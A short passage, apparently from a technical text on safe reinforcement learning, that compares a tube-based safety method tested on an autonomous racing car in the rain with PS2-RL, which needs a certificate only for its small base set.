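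They tested this on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, and it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive racing line at the limits of its grip. This is much stronger practical evidence than PS2-RL has so far, though for a different method. With that method, engineers must still certify the whole tube beforehand, whereas PS2-RL needs a certificate only for its small base set.
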